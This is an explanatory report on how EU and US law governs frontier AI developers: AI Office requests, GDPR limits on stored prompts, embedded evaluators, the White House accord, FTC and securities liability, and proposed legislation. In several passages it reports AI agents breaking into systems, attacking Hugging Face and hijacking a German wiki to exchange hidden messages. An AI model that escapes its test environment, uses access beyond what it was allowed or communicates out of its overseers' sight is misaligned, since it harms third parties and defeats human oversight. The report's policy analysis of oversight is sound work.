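The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The widely reported figure of more than 30 companies refers to a separate set of questions about copyright and training data.

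In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, and on 6 November it sent both more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still did not have an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press.

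In one case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring to exchange messages. OpenAI filed a report, but a Commission spokesman would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported in time.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not found either company in breach.

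### Whether the Act covers a test that escapes

The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and this may be the companies' best defence. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the Hugging Face attack outside the reporting rules, because most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model.

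A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a different reading. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* adds that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could answer that it had planned an isolated test, and that an accident does not count as putting a model on the market.

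The official's reading suits the purpose of the law better, since an unreleased agent can damage a company's systems as badly as a released one. But the wording of the exemption seems to favour the companies, and a court may have to decide. The Commission also has a narrower argument that avoids much of the problem. Under the Code, a company may have to update its Model Report on a model already on the market after a serious incident involving a similar model. The AI Office could therefore ask whether the attack undermined OpenAI's safety case for the models it was selling, even if the research model was exempt.

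### Data protection and stored prompts

European law also limits how much evidence companies may keep. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which prompts often contain. This may include data about people who have never used the model, such as a patient described by a doctor. The GDPR's data minimisation principle allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The company may keep that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires, a rule known as storage limitation.

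Neither principle sets a number of days, but a company that keeps prompts for 30 days should be able to explain why seven would not be enough. Anthropic has not publicly explained this for its own 30-day rule.

A company also needs a legal ground for processing the data. For security and misuse monitoring, AI companies generally rely on "legitimate interests". The company must have a legitimate purpose, the processing must be necessary for that purpose, and the interests of the people whose data is processed must not outweigh it. Preventing a cyberattack is clearly a legitimate purpose. Necessity is harder to show if the company could keep only risk scores, or store the full text only after something looked suspicious. Weighing the interests is also difficult, because nearly all the stored prompts come from innocent users.

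In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can justify developing and deploying AI models. It gave improving cybersecurity as an example but required a case-by-case assessment. The opinion supports the general argument for monitoring, but it did not set a retention period for prompts, so it does not settle whether keeping them for a month is too long.

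A company might instead claim a legal obligation, since the AI Act requires it to reduce systemic risks and report incidents. This is a fairly good basis for keeping records of a particular breach, but a weak one for keeping everyone's prompts, which the Act doesn't explicitly require. The Code mentions "privacy-preserving logging" only as one example of how to monitor a model after release. Other EU law takes precedence over the Code's reporting and five-year retention rules, so a company may have to remove names from an incident file it keeps.

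When a business uses an AI company's service, the business normally decides why personal data is processed, and the AI company acts on its instructions. If the AI company keeps prompts for its own safety work, it may itself become legally responsible for that use, and the customer may have to justify sharing the data. Systems that keep the text in the customer's own storage make this easier, because the AI company's staff cannot read it. But the text still exists for 30 days, and any patient or employee it describes is entitled to the same protection wherever it is stored.

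## Federal pledges, the FTC and securities law

The United States has no federal regulator with the AI Office's powers, and no federal law requires an AI company to write a risk policy or follow one. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House about checking their own safeguards. Nobody can enforce either promise directly. But two much older bodies of law punish companies for misleading consumers or investors, and both can apply to statements about AI safety.

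### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, and can observe training, question staff and follow up problems that might never appear in the product. An outside tester usually gets a finished model and limited time to examine it. Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September and committed Anthropic to using them regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI then made the same commitment.

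The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Their argument is strong because a consulting firm that published a damaging report on Anthropic could lose much more than its evaluation fee.

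Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is better. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

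METR's study of Anthropic's research pace began in August, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Readers of a similar study under the October terms should see much more of the evidence. Anthropic seems to have compromised, because Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

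Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for its evaluators, and so far only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information than METR but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after that review. OpenAI then agreed in November to give METR and three other organisations deep access.

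Six people is a small team for a company that had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to the company filing cited in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says he expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with documents and to leave some unreviewed. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. METR could make up for some of this by sampling, if it chooses the samples itself.

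The restriction on architecture might also prevent METR from explaining to the public what it found if a change in a model's design made the model's reasoning harder for people to read.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. It commits each company to four layers of checks.

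The company must have controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment and stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team must make sure the controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" must assess whether they do. An independent committee of the board must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes these terms at length.

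The structure is sensible, and some companies have to do more than others to meet it. xAI's June policy names no outside reviewer, and the Future of Life Institute had criticised Meta for giving its board no power over deployment decisions. But the accord sets no standard for any of the four layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing. A company could pay a small firm, as its auditor, to spend one week a year confirming that its monitoring software was switched on, send the result to a committee of three directors, and claim to have kept its word.

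The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could close this gap. Until they do, the text provides no overseer other than each company's own board committee. The White House has since assembled an AI task force, but Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes it as aimed more at the industry's leadership than at regulation.

A court could not enforce the accord because it is not a law, sets no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. According to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary, and Trump said they were "morally" binding.

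By early December, none of the six companies appeared to have published an account of how it carried out all four layers. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought in outside evaluators, but both had made that promise before they signed.

### What counts as deceiving consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the test for deception it has used since 1983, the FTC must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

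A false promise about data would be the easiest case for the FTC. If an AI company sold a law firm zero data retention and stored the firm's prompts anyway, the promise would be plainly false, and the firm would have bought the service because of it. A system card that described an outside test nobody had run would also be a false statement of fact, but the FTC might find it harder to show that customers cared.

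OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is harder to enforce because it concerns future conduct. A company that sincerely makes a promise and later breaks it has not necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC would need evidence that the promise was misleading when OpenAI made it or while it remained on OpenAI's website, for example because OpenAI's leaders had already decided not to follow it. OpenAI could then dispute what its wording required, as it did over GPT-5.3-Codex. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material, but OpenAI could try to rebut that by arguing that ordinary ChatGPT users never read the policy.

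This law does little to stop a company from weakening its policy openly. Anthropic announced in February that it was dropping its promise to pause, so customers who signed up afterwards could hardly say that it had misled them. A company that quietly stopped following its policy but left the old text online would face much greater legal risk.

The FTC can also act against an unfair practice without pointing to any promise. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh the injury. This power might suit a case where a company's agents broke into a service and exposed its customers' data.

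For a first violation, the FTC usually orders the company to change its conduct. It can generally seek civil penalties only if the company breaks that order or a specific rule. FTC orders in privacy cases have often lasted 20 years and required regular outside assessments. A similar order could make a voluntary safety promise binding and require regular outside checks on whether the company keeps it.

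### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry in the summer. A source told Reuters that the inquiry began before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to CNA's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI, source says*.

In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget, citing an Axios source, reports that the FTC requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An investigator looking for deception could use these documents to compare what a company told its customers with what it knew. The FTC also plans to seek testimony from top executives.

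Reuters' source said METR would also receive a demand. METR holds an unredacted version of its study of Anthropic, so the FTC might obtain evidence from METR that Anthropic kept from the public.

*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the inquiry but did not say whether it had found any violation or what action might follow. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which could make the agency less willing to confront companies that the administration wants to promote. States can act without the FTC. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October, the day before Engadget reported the subpoenas.

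### Safety statements in a prospectus

A company must disclose its risks before it sells shares to the public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk disclosures take up 93 of the 335 pages in the registration statement Anthropic filed on 26 October, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in the filing by its rival SpaceX.

In the filing, Anthropic describes the decision to release a model as a judgement call. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify the abilities it should restrict. Anthropic also warns that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

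These warnings give investors important information. They also protect Anthropic, because someone who bought shares after reading that the safeguards might fail could not easily sue on the ground that Anthropic had promised they would work. Long lists of risks are therefore normal in such filings, even for companies with more ordinary products.

The protection has a limit, because a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. American courts have let lawsuits go ahead on this basis. Anthropic originally warned that it might recognise an acceleration only afterwards, which could have misled investors because this had already happened. Its amendment a week later came in time, because buyers' main legal claim depends on the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect. The prospect of being sued may have led Anthropic to make a clearer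 admission than it had in its safety policy.

The filing also gives investors little reason to expect Anthropic to keep its safety policy unchanged. thezvi reads the filing as committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators, but to slowing down only if the whole industry does. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it was unilaterally delaying a training run.

An investor who thought the delay had cost them money would probably have no case either. Anthropic says on the cover of the prospectus that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Outside shareholders can't easily change its course, because a trust elects most of the directors and the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

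### What an investor would have to prove

If Anthropic's final prospectus falsely stated that the company monitored every internal agent, people who bought shares in the offering could sue under the Securities Act of 1933. They would have to prove that the statement was false and that a reasonable investor would have considered it important, but not that Anthropic lied on purpose or, usually, that they had read the statement. The directors and the banks selling the shares could also be liable, unless they had investigated with reasonable care. The banks, which include Goldman Sachs, therefore have their own reason to check what Anthropic says about safety.

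If shares sold at $100 fell to $80 when the truth came out, each buyer could claim up to $20 a share. Anthropic could reduce that amount by proving that part of the fall, such as $5, came from a general drop in technology shares. If the price rose to $120, the buyers would get nothing, however dangerous the gap in monitoring had been.

Investors who sue over statements outside the prospectus, such as a later system card or interview, generally have to use the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and prove more. They must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that the falsehood caused their loss. This law already applies to Google and Meta because their shares trade publicly. Under either act, a vague statement such as "we take safety seriously" is rarely enough for a lawsuit, which gives companies another reason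 to be vague.

People who own no shares have none of these claims. A hospital whose records an AI agent deleted might sue for its own losses, but it would have to show that the developer was at fault and that this caused the damage. Someone who faces more danger because a company broke its safety policy generally has no claim. Private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. Only shareholders can enforce Anthropic's legal duty to consider its public purpose. If a company is listed on a stock exchange, Delaware law requires shareholders suing over this duty to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

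### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei wants Congress to make some of these promises compulsory. In his November essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mathur reports that his main argument is that one careless company could endanger the public even if most others followed safety standards.

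His outline has five parts. Developers would have to assess the risks of their frontier models before training them or using them internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models and could block a release or an internal training run. Developers would have to accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones. The law would bar companies from training or deploying models that crossed capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

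Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares the powers to block models to a licence to train. Together, these powers would turn the if-then promise found in most risk policies into law, with an agency deciding whether the safeguards were good enough. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power used for research, but prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. He wants states to remain largely free to set stricter rules, and thinks complying with the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. OpenAI published its own call for limits the same day, but Parekh points out that the company named no government role or means of enforcement.

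Some critics doubt the thresholds would work. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, told Business Standard that Amodei himself concedes the necessary measures of capability are still being developed (*Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*). Anthropic defined its own automated-research threshold three times in under five months, which supports Desai's point. Desai also suspects that American companies want rules that will keep out cheaper Chinese competitors.

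Others think the proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says that nothing in them would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The 90-day waiting period could keep each model from helping to build the next one, since Anthropic finished training its recent unreleased models roughly a month or two apart. But it would not limit how much a model could contribute afterward, so it does not answer Yoon's objection.

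Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. They fear that an official "stamp of approval" would let companies continue dangerous work. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

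Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of the essay's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill the company has supported was its own draft, which contained none of the essay's sensible measures. Amodei promises to make the legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

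The Trump administration prefers self-policing. Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and in June 2026 he set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The accord likewise includes the statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Self-policing has some advantages, since companies know their own systems best and can change a safeguard in days, while Congress might need years. But it does not address Amodei's point about the careless company, which would be the least likely to police itself well.

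The accord's signatories acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that more members of Congress are speaking up but that there are not quite enough votes for this yet.
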